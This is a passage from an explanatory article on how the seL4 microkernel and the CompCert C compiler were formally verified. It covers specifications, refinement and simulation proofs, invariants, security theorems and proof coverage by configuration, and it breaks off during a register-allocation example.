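# The verified kernel seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert: what they proved, what they cost, and what they suggest for AI alignment

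## What it means to prove a program correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a precise description requires. seL4 and CompCert are two of the best-known verified programs. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, and a group at the Australian research institute NICTA reported its verification in 2009. CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C, which Xavier Leroy and his colleagues developed at the French institute INRIA. Each has a proof that a computer has checked. They bear on whether anyone can write software without errors, and on whether a few small parts proved correct could help with AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend.

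A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode. It hands out memory and processor time, and it keeps one program from reading or overwriting another's data. A bug in the kernel can do more damage than a bug in an ordinary program, because it may let something like a text editor read every password on the machine. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009), which describes the kernel's proof, starts from the fact that kernel code has unlimited access to the hardware, so any fault in it can undermine all the software that runs above it.

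A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into instructions that a processor can execute. It can silently produce the wrong instructions, which engineers call miscompilation, and the programmer won't find the mistake by rereading the source because it isn't there. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives a five-line example. The function sets x to 1 and y to 255 and returns whether x is greater than y, which in C should be 0, for "no". A version of the GCC compiler that shipped with Ubuntu Linux turned this into code that returned 1 at every optimisation setting. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* starts from the danger to people who prove things about source code, because a compiler bug can void all the guarantees they have proved.

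### A small proof in full

A proof needs something to prove. The specification is a precise statement, in logic, of what a program must do, and a program has functional correctness when every one of its behaviours is one that the specification allows. A function that finds the middle of two positions in a list is small enough to treat completely:

```c
int midpoint(int low, int high) {
    return (low + high) / 2;
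}
```

Binary search relies on this calculation. To find an entry in a sorted list, the search looks at the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeats. `low` and `high` mark the part of the list that remains.

The specification has two parts. The precondition is what the caller must guarantee, which here is that 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ M, where M = 2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647 is the largest number that a 32-bit signed integer can hold. The postcondition is what must be true when the function returns, which here is that the result is the average of low and high, rounded down. The precondition, code and postcondition form a Hoare triple, named after the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare. The idea is older than the name, and Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces it through Robert Floyd in 1967 to a paper that Alan Turing wrote in 1949.

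The function correctly returns 5 for 0 and 10, and 3 for 3 and 4. If low = 1,500,000,000 and high = 2,000,000,000, both satisfy the precondition, but their sum, 3,500,000,000, exceeds M. In Java the sum wraps round to a negative number and the function returns −397,483,648. In C the overflow is undefined behaviour, which means that the language standard places no limits on what the program may do.

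This bug has a history. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, recounts how he wrote the same line for Java's standard library, where it sat for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. The failure needs an array of roughly a billion elements, and few test suites contain one. One of his repairs is to compute `low + (high - low) / 2`, and for this version a proof goes through:

1. Let d = high − low. Since 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ M, d lies between 0 and M, so the subtraction cannot overflow.
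2. Let h be d / 2 rounded down. Then 0 ≤ h ≤ d.
3. Hence low ≤ low + h ≤ low + d = high ≤ M, so the addition cannot overflow either.
4. The exact average of low and high is low + d / 2. Since low is a whole number, rounding this down gives low + h, which is what the function returns.

Each step of the proof relies only on the precondition, not on particular values of low and high, so the conclusion holds for all of the roughly 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs that satisfy it. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 73 years. Applying the same method to the original line exposes the bug. The addition is safe only if low + high ≤ M, but the precondition guarantees only that low + high ≤ 2M.

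`midpoint` contains no loop. For programs that repeat steps or keep data between requests, a proof needs invariants, which are statements about the program's state that hold before and after every operation. The invariant of binary search is that if the list contains the entry, the entry lies between positions low and high. This is true at the start, when that range is the whole list. Each round preserves it, because the list is sorted and the search discards only the half where the entry cannot be. If the range becomes empty, the entry was never in the list. In a kernel, an invariant might state that in a list linked in both directions, every backward link points to the right element. The proof must then show that no operation in the kernel damages the list, including operations that have nothing to do with it. Around 80% of the properties that Klein and colleagues proved concern the preservation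 of invariants.

### Who checks the proof

Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contains a binary search that Bentley proved correct and then tested. Bloch discovered that it has the same overflow bug, which had gone unnoticed for two decades. Bentley had described the critical line as setting a variable to the average of two others, rounded down. This holds for mathematical integers but not always for 32-bit integers, because their sum can overflow. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) had already distinguished the two, giving one axiom for arithmetic without an upper limit and alternatives for three treatments of overflow. Bloch concludes that a proof is insufficient and that programmers must also test.

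A proof assistant guards against part of this. It is a program in which people write proofs and a small core checks every step. The seL4 team used one called Isabelle/HOL, and Leroy used Coq, since renamed Rocq. A person enters proof steps, and the assistant fills in routine parts and displays whatever remains to be proved. Coq builds a complete record of the finished proof, which its core then checks again, and Isabelle can export proofs for an independent checker. People cannot skip a step because it looks evident. But the check is relative to the definitions that people supply. If someone had defined C integers as having no upper limit, the assistant would have accepted Bentley's reasoning, which is why both projects put effort into describing machine arithmetic exactly.

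The trusted computing base is everything that the proof does not check but that must be right for the guarantee to hold. Security engineers often use the term more broadly, for every part on which security depends, proved or not. Leroy's list for CompCert includes the formal definitions of the source language and of the processor's instructions, the unproved parts of the compiler, such as the parser and the assembler, the tools that turn the Coq development into a runnable program, and Coq itself. He worries least about Coq, and thinks the delicate question is whether the formal definition of C agrees with the C that programmers use. No proof can settle that, because the C they use is defined by a standard written in English and by habit.

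### Proof beside testing and other methods

Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence is slightly too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with finitely many inputs could be tested on all of them. With 8-bit integers, `midpoint` has 8,256 valid pairs, and a complete test takes an instant. With 32-bit integers, a complete test would take 73 years, so in practice testing excludes failure only on the inputs that somebody ran. Showing that a program is correct takes a different kind of evidence from showing that it is faulty. In a quiz on binary search in Communications of the ACM, one failing case was enough to rule out each faulty version, but the correct version required an argument.

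Random testing, or fuzzing, uses computer-generated inputs to reach cases that no tester would have thought of. Yang and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently miscompiled some valid program. Adding their random programs to GCC's standard tests barely increased the share of GCC's code that was exercised, yet the programs exposed bugs that the standard tests had missed. So running a line of code during a test is weak evidence that the line is right. Fuzzing results also depend on which part of a program receives the random inputs. Random valid pairs passed directly to the faulty `midpoint` make it overflow about half the time, but random searches through lists of a thousand elements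 never do.

Static analysis examines a program's text without running it. An analyser that looks for integer overflow would probably flag the faulty line. The best such tools can show that a whole class of defects is absent, but an overflow analyser does not check whether the function returns the average. Model checking automatically explores every state that a program, or a simplified model of it, can reach. By 2009 model checkers could confirm that device drivers call the operating system's functions in a permitted order. They are limited by the number of states, which each additional 32-bit variable can multiply by about four billion.

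A type-safe language excludes certain errors by design, which limits the damage from Bloch's bug but does not remove the bug itself. In C, the negative midpoint leads the program to read memory outside the array, with unpredictable results, whereas in Java the same mistake stops the program with an error message.

A proof of functional correctness rules out every kind of departure from the specification, as long as the trusted computing base is sound. Klein and colleagues judged in 2009 that the automatic methods could not yet deliver this for a realistic kernel. They were hardly neutral, having just done it interactively with a great deal of labour, but they also had figures to support them. Student projects and the adaptation of seL4 to a second type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification uncovered another 144. The comparison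 somewhat overstates the advantage of proof, because ordinary use is not a determined test campaign. Still, many of the 144 were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and many of these could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

### Correct is not the same as secure

Suppose a function compares a typed password with the stored one, and its specification requires the answer "yes" if they match and "no" otherwise. The programmer compares letter by letter and stops at the first difference. The function is correct, but it takes slightly longer to answer when the first letter is right than when it is wrong. An attacker who can measure time precisely enough can therefore work out the password one letter at a time. For eight lower-case letters, that takes at most 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion. The proof doesn't rule out this attack because the specification doesn't cover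 timing, and a proof only establishes what the specification requires. A specification can also explicitly allow harmful behavior. If a file server's specification lets any user read any file, a correct server will give any file to any user who requests it.

Klein and colleagues raise a cynic's objection that such a proof shows only that the program has the same bugs as its specification. They accept this, but reply that seL4's abstract specification is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, which makes it easier to reason about. They could add that many attacks do not depend on a bad specification. A buffer overflow, in which an oversized input spills into neighbouring memory, exploits code that departs from what its designers intended, and functional correctness rules it out. Leroy gives an example of a specification that a useless program can meet. Under his definition,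 a compiler that rejects every program counts as verified, because it never produces wrong code.

Security therefore requires a further proof that the specification itself prevents attackers from doing certain things. Many properties proved of the specification then hold for the code too, but not all. Confidentiality is a difficult case because it concerns what an observer could infer by comparing runs with different secrets, while a Hoare triple describes one run at a time.

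### Why two finished examples matter

seL4 is a counterexample to the common belief among programmers that any sizeable body of code must contain bugs. Earlier serious attempts to verify general-purpose kernels had all fallen short of a complete proof. CompCert's success makes it harder to attribute seL4's to a quirk of one team or tool, because the two groups used different proof assistants and verified different kinds of program. A kernel manages shared memory and hardware interrupts, while a compiler translates one text into another. One weakness of the 2009 seL4 proof is that it relies on the C compiler being correct, which is the kind of property proved for CompCert.

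However, we can't tell from one success how many similar attempts would fail or what they would cost. We also can't infer much from a kernel of 8,700 lines of C about a program a thousand times that size. The second example helps less than one might hope, because both teams chose targets that suited the method. The seL4 group designed their kernel with the proof in mind, and Leroy could start from a language that already had a written standard. Most software has no such starting point. Yang and colleagues observe that even for ordinary compilers, nobody had precisely written down the specifications that a verification tool would need to check.

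## What the seL4 kernel's proof establishes

seL4 had no written standard to start from, so its developers wrote the specification themselves. They ended up describing the kernel three times, in increasing detail, and proved that each description allows only behaviour that the more abstract one allows. The most detailed description is the C code itself.

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it contains only what cannot run outside the processor's privileged mode. File systems, networking and nearly all device drivers run above it as ordinary programs. The kernel itself manages threads (running sequences of instructions), memory, messages between programs, and capabilities. A capability is a token that the kernel guards on a program's behalf. It refers to one object, such as a thread or a block of memory, and fixes what its holder may do with that object. A program without a capability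 for an object has no way to use it.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

The abstract specification describes what every kernel call does but not how. It is 4,900 lines of Isabelle/HOL, and it represents data as sets, trees and functions, which are easy to reason about but would be slow in a real kernel. The interface with user programs is specified down to the bit, including how programs encode their arguments and how the kernel reports errors. The specification mostly uses 32-bit machine words rather than unlimited integers, which makes an overflow bug like the one in Bentley's binary search unlikely. Where several results would be acceptable, it permits all of them.

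The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms and is 13,000 lines long. To produce it, the developers wrote a 5,700-line prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. Kernel engineers could run the prototype, and when connected to a simulated processor it served real user programs, including part of Iguana, an embedded operating system. The proof doesn't depend on the translator being correct, because the theorems are about the Isabelle text it produced, not the Haskell.

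Programmers then wrote the 8,700 lines of C by hand. A Haskell kernel would have needed Haskell's runtime system, which is much bigger than seL4 and reclaims memory in a way unsuited to real-time work. The translation into Isabelle does matter here, because if it got the meaning of C wrong, the theorem would be about a different program. Klein and colleagues therefore modelled memory as the hardware presents it, as a function from addresses to bytes, and built the C types on top of that. They also kept the C simple, with no `goto`, no calls through function pointers, and no pointers to local variables. The C code takes up 15,000 lines in Isabelle.

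### Refinement, one operation at a time

The team turned each description into a state machine so that they could compare them. A state contains the memory, the registers and the kernel's own data, and an operation such as a kernel call leads from one state to another. The three machines are A (the abstract specification), E (the executable specification) and C (the C code). All three include the same model of user programs, which can change anything they have access to, in any way and at any moment. The theorems therefore cover well-behaved, careless and hostile programs.

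E refines A if every behaviour of E is also a behaviour of A. Runs can be arbitrarily long, so nobody can compare them one by one. A technique called forward simulation reduces the problem to single operations. It needs a relation R(s, σ), which holds when the detailed state s of E and the abstract state σ of A describe the same situation. Let E(s) be the set of states to which an operation can lead from s, and A(σ) the set to which the corresponding abstract operation can lead from σ. These are sets because a description may leave a choice open. The condition is:

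> Whenever R(s, σ) holds and s′ is in E(s), there is a σ′ in A(σ) such that R(s′, σ′) holds.

If the starting states are also related, the condition applies again after every operation, so any run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of E has a corresponding run σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, … of A. R must relate only states that look alike to user programs, so that whatever a program observes under E, it could also have observed under A. The same R has to work for every operation in the kernel.

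The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, is an example. Suppose that threads P and Q are ready to run, P with priority 200 and Q with priority 100, and that a third thread, D, also with priority 200, is waiting for a message. The abstract state σ records only that P and Q are runnable and D is not, and it contains no queues. The abstract scheduler may select any runnable thread or the idle thread, which is meant for times when there is nothing to do. So A(σ) has three members, one with P running, one with Q running and one with the idle thread running.

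The detailed state s has a queue for each priority. The queue for priority 200 contains D and then P, because the kernel has not yet removed D, and the queue for priority 100 contains Q. The executable scheduler searches from the highest priority down. It finds D, removes it from the queue because it is not runnable, then finds P and switches to it. E(s) therefore has a single member s′, in which P is running and the queue for priority 200 contains only P.

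The proof can now take σ′ to be the member of A(σ) in which P is running. P is the current thread in both s′ and σ′, no thread has changed between runnable and waiting, and D's removal from the queue needs no counterpart because σ′ has no queues. So R(s′, σ′) holds. The actual proof applies this argument to all related states at once.

The abstract scheduler may select the idle thread even when other threads are ready. A kernel that always idled would satisfy this part of the abstract specification, much as a compiler that rejects every program counts as verified in Leroy's example. The rule that higher-priority threads run first appears only in the executable specification. A separate theorem, that the C code refines the executable specification, establishes that the code follows this rule.

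That theorem has the same form, with a different R. When the C code changes the priority of a queued thread, it follows pointers through an array of queues, removes the thread from one queue and, if the thread is runnable, inserts it into another. R then holds only if the pointers in memory represent the lists that the executable specification would have produced.

Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification E refines the abstract specification A, and that the C code refines E. Every behaviour of the C code is therefore also a behaviour of A, so the C code refines A. Anyone who proves a Hoare triple about A has also proved it for the C code, without having to examine the code.

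### Why deleting an object is safe

The scheduler example works only if the queues contain threads. If an entry pointed to memory that had since been reused for something else, the search would read garbage and the correspondence would fail. The proof relies on more than 150 invariants to rule out such cases. Some are the kind of rule a type-safe language enforces, such as that objects do not overlap and that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. Others require lists and trees to be well formed. The hardest, which took most of the proof effort, are specific to how seL4 works. One of the simpler of these is that if a capability to reply to a thread exists, that thread must be waiting for a reply.

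Deletion shows why such rules are necessary. A program that holds an untyped capability, meaning a capability for a block of free memory, can turn parts of the block into kernel objects. Later it may want the memory back for another purpose. This is safe only if nothing anywhere in the system still refers to an object in the block, and searching the whole memory would take too long. The kernel keeps a tree that records which capability came from which, and in this case it merely checks whether the untyped capability has children in the tree. That takes one comparison of pointers. Three invariants connect this local check to the whole system:

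1. If an object is live, which means that it contains references to other objects, then a capability to it exists somewhere in memory.
2. If an untyped capability covers part of the memory of another capability, it is a descendant of that capability in the tree.
3. If a capability refers to a kernel object inside the memory of an untyped capability, it is a descendant of that untyped capability.

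If the untyped capability u has no children, its block contains no live object. Any live object there would have a capability to it, by invariant 1, and that capability would descend from u, by invariant 3. In the same way, invariant 2 rules out a second untyped capability that covers part of the block and whose holder is about to build something there.

seL4 maintains a symmetry invariant: if object x refers to object y, then y contains a reference that leads back to x, directly or indirectly. The dead objects in the block contain no references, so no object outside it can refer to them. The kernel can therefore reuse the memory without leaving a dangling reference. The proof must also show that deletion preserves all the invariants on which this argument relies.

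### A kernel designed for its proof

The designers avoided features that would have made such arguments much longer. Suppose the kernel executes step A and then step B, which relies on what A set up. If other code can run in between, the proof must show that no such code can disturb what B needs. With several processors, other code can run between almost any two instructions, so the proof covers only a kernel running on one processor.

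Even on one processor, a device can raise an interrupt at any time while the kernel is running. seL4 runs with interrupts mostly disabled and checks for waiting interrupts at a few chosen points. If it finds one, it abandons the current system call, returns to the boundary between kernel and user program, handles the interrupt, and restarts the call. The restarted call checks all its preconditions again, so the proof needs no special conditions for the point of interruption. Nearly all calls are short enough to need no such points; the exception is destroying an object, which can take arbitrarily long. The kernel records its progress in the last capability that refers to the object, and if another thread tries to destroy the same object, the work continues from there.

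All device drivers except the timer's run outside the kernel. The code that decides how much memory each program gets also runs outside it, so the proof has to show only that the allocation mechanism works, not that the allocation policy is sensible. Moving drivers and policy code out of the kernel does not make them correct, and a system that depends on them can still fail if they are wrong.

Earlier kernel verifiers had accepted slower kernels to make verification feasible. A group at UCLA in the 1970s reported that its simplifications had slowed its kernel by a factor of ten. seL4 took 224 processor cycles to send a one-way message, while a comparable kernel with a hand-written assembly routine took 206. In 2009, Klein and colleagues had not yet verified the fast C code behind the 224-cycle figure, but its proof was complete within five years.

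### What the theorem excludes

The team strengthened forward simulation to show also that E and C never fail and always have defined behaviour. The kernel therefore cannot crash. For every pointer access in the C code, the proof shows that the pointer is not null and properly aligned. It also shows that every kernel call terminates and returns to the user program.

Refinement itself rules out missed argument checks. If the C code failed to reject a malformed argument, it would do something the abstract specification does not allow, and the simulation would fail at that operation. For the same reason, a user program cannot subvert the kernel with a buffer overflow. These guarantees depend on assumptions about the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware.

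A kernel call that terminates may still take too long for a machine that must meet deadlines. The group's separate analysis of the machine code gave upper limits on how long kernel calls take on an older Arm processor. Heiser (2026), in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics*, reports that the analysis became outdated when Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take, and that his group has since re-established it for open-source RISC-V processors.

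### What verification found

Most of the serious errors were found before anyone tried to prove anything about the C code. Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes fixed bugs in the design or the algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier. Typical bugs were missing checks on user input, side effects in the middle of an operation that broke an invariant elsewhere, and assumptions about the kernel's state that were not always true. The executable specification also contained a surprising number of typos, although people had been running and testing the prototype.

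Verification of the C code came next, and it found 144 defects beyond the 16 already known. That is about 17 per thousand lines, far above the one to three that Heiser cites as a rule of thumb for ordinary software, presumably because the code had not yet been through years of use. None of the 144 was a flaw in an algorithm, because the programmers had followed a detailed specification that was already verified. One defect involved the interrupt controller, which returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting. The kernel tested for this value nearly everywhere, but in one place it tested for zero instead.

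The team made 54 changes to the C code purely to help the proof. It also made another 78 changes to the specifications, 34 of them to reveal limits of the implementation that users should know about. A refinement proof establishes that two descriptions agree, so where they disagreed, people had to decide which one was wrong. The 500 changes suggest that a specification nobody has tried to prove anything about is likely to contain many mistakes.

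According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. The Foundation is reporting on a kernel whose development it oversees, but outsiders can check the claim because the code and proofs are public. The theorem already implies that there should be no such defects, so the record is useful mainly as evidence that the formal model of C and the proof assistant contain no serious mistake.

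### Integrity, authority and secrets

Functional correctness does not show that the abstract specification protects programs from one another. By 2009 the group had proved security properties of a simplified model of access control, but had not connected that proof to the kernel. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the theorems that connected them. The theorems concern a system with an access policy, which specifies which other components each component may write to, read from or send messages to.

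Authority confinement means that no component can acquire more authority than the policy allows, whatever sequence of kernel calls it makes. This is an invariant, so if every capability in the system is within the policy before a kernel call, every capability is within it afterwards. Integrity means that a component can change only what the policy lets it change, and cannot get the kernel to make a forbidden change on its behalf. Confinement also limits reading. According to an article on seL4 by RISC-V International, the body behind the RISC-V processor standard, the integrity proof sets an upper limit on which regions of memory each thread can read.

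Both properties concern a single run of the system, so Hoare triples can express them. The team could therefore prove them about the abstract specification, where a capability is a simple value rather than a pattern of bits, and use refinement to show that they also hold for the C code. Klein and colleagues reported in 2014 that these proofs took significantly less effort than the proof of functional correctness.

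A proof of confidentiality has to compare two runs. If the policy allows no information to flow from component H to component L, then two states that look the same to L but contain different secrets of H must still look the same to L after the same operation. Refinement does not automatically preserve this property. In the earlier example, the specification lets the scheduler select P or Q. A kernel that selects P when a secret bit is 0 and Q when it is 1 always obeys that specification, but anyone who sees which thread runs learns the bit. For confidentiality, the specification must leave no choice open that a secret could influence.

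The finished theorem therefore depends on how the system is set up. It holds between security domains, groups of threads that take turns on a fixed schedule, but not between arbitrary threads. On 32-bit Arm it also rules out covert storage channels, as microkerneldude's *seL4 integrity enforcement proved for RISC-V* (2021) notes. In such a channel, two programs that are forbidden to communicate use shared stored data as a signal, such as whether a table is full. The theorem does not cover signals sent through timing.

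The Foundation lists availability as another security property, meaning that one application cannot interfere with another's access to resources. For memory, this follows from the design, because the kernel has no memory of its own to allocate. A program must supply the memory for any new kernel object from what it already holds, so it cannot exhaust another program's share.

### From C to machine code

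In 2009 the team had to trust the compiler, GCC, which is many times the size of seL4. A later project removed this assumption through translation validation, which checks the compiler's output instead of proving the compiler correct.

GCC compiles the kernel as usual. The checking tools then describe what the machine code does, using a formal model of Arm's instructions developed by researchers in Cambridge. They split the claim that the machine code refines the C code into many smaller claims and pass these to SMT solvers, programs that automatically decide whether a logical formula can be true. If all the smaller claims hold, the machine code refines the C code, which in turn refines the abstract specification, so everything proved about the specification also applies to the machine code.

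Translation validation catches compiler bugs and also a subtler problem, which RISC-V International describes in a separate article on the binary proof. The compiler's developers and the kernel's verifiers may have read the C standard differently, so the result could be wrong even if both worked carefully. Translation validation compares the machine code directly with the meaning of C that the kernel's proof uses, so a difference that matters makes the check fail.

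The check depends on more tools being correct. Isabelle does not recheck the solvers' answers, and Klein and colleagues concede that the result is not, strictly speaking, a single theorem in Isabelle/HOL. The check also covers only the machine code it was run on, so someone has to rerun it after a change to the kernel or the compiler settings. Rerunning it takes far less work than proving theorems by hand.

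### Which versions have which proofs

Each theorem applies to a particular combination of kernel version, processor type and build options. The table draws on the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and the Foundation's more recent announcements from summer 2026. A dash means that the Foundation lists no finished proof.

| Version | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
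|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hosting virtual machines | yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | see below |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | yes | – | – | – |
| Real-time version, 64-bit RISC-V | yes | – | – | – |
| Real-time version, 64-bit Arm | in progress | – | – | – |
| Any version with several cores | – | – | – | – |

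The full set of proofs exists only for 32-bit Arm, an older type of processor. Sources disagree on whether 64-bit RISC-V has a current machine-code proof. The group completed one in 2021, and *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the university team that created the kernel, still includes it, but the Foundation's list does not. Anyone who needs that proof should check the exact version. The *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* describe a Foundation-funded project to strengthen and extend the checking tools.

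The newest security result is a proof of confidentiality on 64-bit Arm, which the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced in the summer of 2026. The proof came from Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original verification. It required new techniques because this version of the kernel supports virtual processors and floating-point arithmetic. The kernel loads their data into physical registers, where it may remain after the kernel switches to another thread, so the proof had to show that nobody can read the leftover data.

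The real-time version gives each thread a limited budget of processor time, so that critical and less critical tasks can share a machine. It changes much of the kernel's code and interface. Its functional correctness proof on RISC-V appears in the *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), which also notes that work on the real-time proofs uncovered a number of the defects fixed in that release. These defects were in code that had not yet been verified, seventeen years after the first seL4 proof.

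The largest gap in the proofs is multicore processors, which now make up most of those on sale. Lewis (2024), in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, describes seL4 as the world's most highly assured kernel, but "only when running on a single core". The proofs assume that nothing interferes with the steps of a kernel call, and a second core running kernel code at the same time could violate that assumption. In the existing multicore version, all cores share one kernel, and a lock lets only one core run it at a time. This version is unverified, and the Foundation reports that people have found defects in it.

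Developers now favour a multikernel design, which runs an independent copy of the kernel on each core. Each copy handles its calls one at a time, much as the present proofs assume. The design also avoids the lock, which according to the summit abstracts adds around 50% overhead to critical operations. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the multikernel verification project to finish in the third quarter of 2028. Until then, anyone who wants the guarantee has to run seL4 on a single core.

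## What the CompCert compiler's proof establishes

CompCert's proof establishes semantic preservation, which means that compiled code behaves as the source program's meaning prescribes. The theorem covers every C program that anyone might compile with CompCert, whereas the seL4 theorems cover a single program and have to be proved again for each new version of the kernel.

### The theorem and its conditions

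Let S be a source program in C and T the assembly program that CompCert produces from it. Leroy and his colleagues proved the following in Coq:

> If CompCert compiles S to T without reporting an error, and no possible execution of S has undefined behaviour, then every observable behaviour of T is also an observable behaviour of S.

CompCert's *Context and motivations* defines observable behaviour as the program's input and output, its accesses to variables marked as volatile (which may be hardware devices), and whether it finishes, runs for ever or stops on an error. Running time and memory use are not included, so if a programmer rewrites the password check from earlier to always take the same amount of time, the theorem does not guarantee that the compiled version will too.

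The theorem holds in one direction only, because C leaves some choices to the compiler. In `f() + g()`, either function may run first. If both print something, S has two possible behaviours and T has one. The same refinement relation holds between seL4's C code and its abstract specification, except that here the source program serves as the specification.

When CompCert reports an error, it produces no code, so the user cannot end up with wrong code. It reports errors for syntax and type errors, and for programs that exceed its capacity, such as one containing a function with more than 4 GB of local variables on a 32-bit machine. Leroy considers how many useful programs compile successfully to be a matter of quality, which testing should determine.

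The condition about undefined behaviour is harder for the user to meet, because CompCert does not check it. Someone has to show by other means, such as static analysis or a proof about the source, that S never divides by zero or reads outside an array. What counts as undefined depends on CompCert's formal definition of C, which defines some behaviour that the standard does not, such as signed overflow. The faulty `midpoint` therefore returns a negative number when the sum is too large, as it does in Java, and up to that point the theorem still applies. It gives no guarantee once the binary search uses this number as an array index.

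Even if S runs into an error, the version of the theorem in CompCert's *Module Complements* guarantees that T has the same input and output up to that point. T may differ from S only by doing something more definite in place of the error. So if a program prints a warning and then reads outside an array, the compiled program still prints the warning, but the theorem doesn't restrict what it does afterwards.

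The guarantee also applies only to programs that CompCert has compiled in full, so it doesn't cover a library compiled with GCC, according to CompCert's website. S is the tree-shaped data structure that the compiler builds after reading and type-checking the source text, and T is a similar structure for assembly language. The preprocessor, some early simplifications of the source, the assembler and the linker have no proof. The parser had none in 2009, but CompCert's release notes list a verified one from 2014. According to CompCert's current manual, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms are proved. Wang, Xu and colleagues have extended a variant of CompCert with a verified assembler that produces standard object files.

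Most users care about the theorem because it means that whatever someone has proved about S also holds for T, as with refinement in seL4. For example, if S always prints a prime number and then exits normally, so does T. The same is true of any other specification that excludes undefined behaviour.

### From C to assembly in nine translations

C and assembly language are too far apart for a manageable proof in one leap. CompCert puts eight intermediate languages between them, each with its own formal definition:

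| From | To | What the translation does |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert C | Clight | moves side effects out of expressions |
| Clight | C#minor | reduces C's loops to one kind and makes memory accesses explicit |
| C#minor | Cminor | gives variables whose address the program uses a place on the stack |
| Cminor | CminorSel | picks combined operations that the processor offers |
| CminorSel | RTL | turns each function into a graph of simple instructions that use any number of temporaries |
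| RTL | LTL | replaces the temporaries with processor registers and stack slots |
| LTL | Linear | arranges the graph as a list with labels and jumps |
| Linear | Mach | fixes the layout of each function's stack memory |
| Mach | Asm | expands the result into the processor's own instructions |

While the program is in RTL, the compiler also runs its main optimisations to improve it. They calculate constants in advance, remove repeated calculations and copy short functions into the places that call them. The manual lists 15 passes in all. CompCert's *Module Compiler*, the file that assembles the whole proof, chains 21 steps, because it includes small clean-up steps and runs one of them twice. Command-line options control six of the 21.

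In 2009, Leroy described the compiler as textbook technology from the early 1990s. He used so many intermediate languages because it was easier to reason about each small variation as a separate language. He also found many of the plain translations that compiler textbooks treat as obvious surprisingly hard to prove correct.

Each pass has its own simulation proof. As with seL4, this needs a relation between states, written s ~ t when state s of the pass's input program and state t of its output program describe the same situation. The condition is:

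> Whenever s ~ t and s can step to s′, there is a series of steps from t to some t′, with the same input and output, such that s′ ~ t′.

CompCert's developers call this a forward simulation. The seL4 team uses that name for the opposite direction, in which every step of the detailed program needs a counterpart in the abstract one. CompCert's direction is easier to prove for a compiler, because the proof can take the source language's instructions one kind at a time and look at the code that the pass generates for each. But the theorem starts from what T does, so the direction has to be reversed at some point. That is possible because assembly code is deterministic:

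1. Suppose S has no undefined behaviour and, on some given input, behaves in way B.
2. By the simulation, T can also behave in way B on that input.
3. T makes no choices of its own, so on that input it has only one behaviour.
4. Whatever T does is therefore B, which is a behaviour of S.

The proofs for separate passes are also simple to combine. Suppose one pass relates state s to state t, and the next relates t to u, so that together they relate s to u. A step from s gives a series of steps from t, and each of these gives a series of steps from u. The final states are again related, so the two passes together satisfy the same condition as each one alone. *Module Compiler* combines all 21 passes this way and reverses the direction once, at the end. It does so for a version of C with a fixed order of evaluation, and then shows that C permits this order. A programmer who adds an optimisation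 has to prove this condition only for the new pass.

### One expression through one pass

The translation from CminorSel to RTL breaks expressions into single operations. Take the repaired midpoint, `low + (high - low) / 2`. Leaving aside that CompCert would already have replaced the division with something faster, the result looks like this:

```
1: t1 = high - low
2: t2 = t1 / 2
3: t3 = low + t2
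4: return t3
```

With low = 3 and high = 10, the temporaries t1, t2 and t3 receive 7, 3 and 6, and 6 is the right answer. The proof has to cover every expression and every value. It shows that, for any expression e, if the temporaries for the program's variables hold the right values beforehand, then running the code for e leaves the value of e in its designated temporary and does not change any other temporary that the program still needs. The proof is by induction, so it assumes this claim for the parts of an expression and derives it for the whole.

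This is immediate for a constant or a variable. For a sum a + b, the generated code calculates a, then b, then adds the results. By assumption, the code for a leaves the value of a in its temporary, and the code for b leaves the value of b in another temporary without changing the first. The final instruction therefore adds the right two numbers. The same argument works for subtraction, and for division if the divisor isn't zero.

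In the example, `high - low` and the constant 2 satisfy the claim, so `(high - low) / 2` does too, and so does the whole expression. The induction fails without the part of the claim about not changing other temporaries. If the code for `(high - low) / 2` overwrote the temporary that holds `low`, line 3 would add the wrong number.

### An untrusted allocator and a proved checker

RTL code can use any number of temporaries, but a processor has a small number of registers, and values that don't fit in them have to go into slower memory. Register allocation decides where each temporary goes. Two temporaries can share a register if the program never needs both values at once.

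To find out, CompCert works backwards through the code and determines which temporaries are live at each point, meaning that a later instruction may still read their present value. Before line 1 of the midpoint code, low and high are live. Before line 2 it is low and t1, before line 3 it is low and t2, and before line 4 only t3. So low conflicts with high, t1 and t2, and there are no other conflicts. Two registers are enough for the five temporaries. Register A can hold low and later t3, while register B holds high, then t1, then t2:

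```
1: B = B - A
2: B = B / 2
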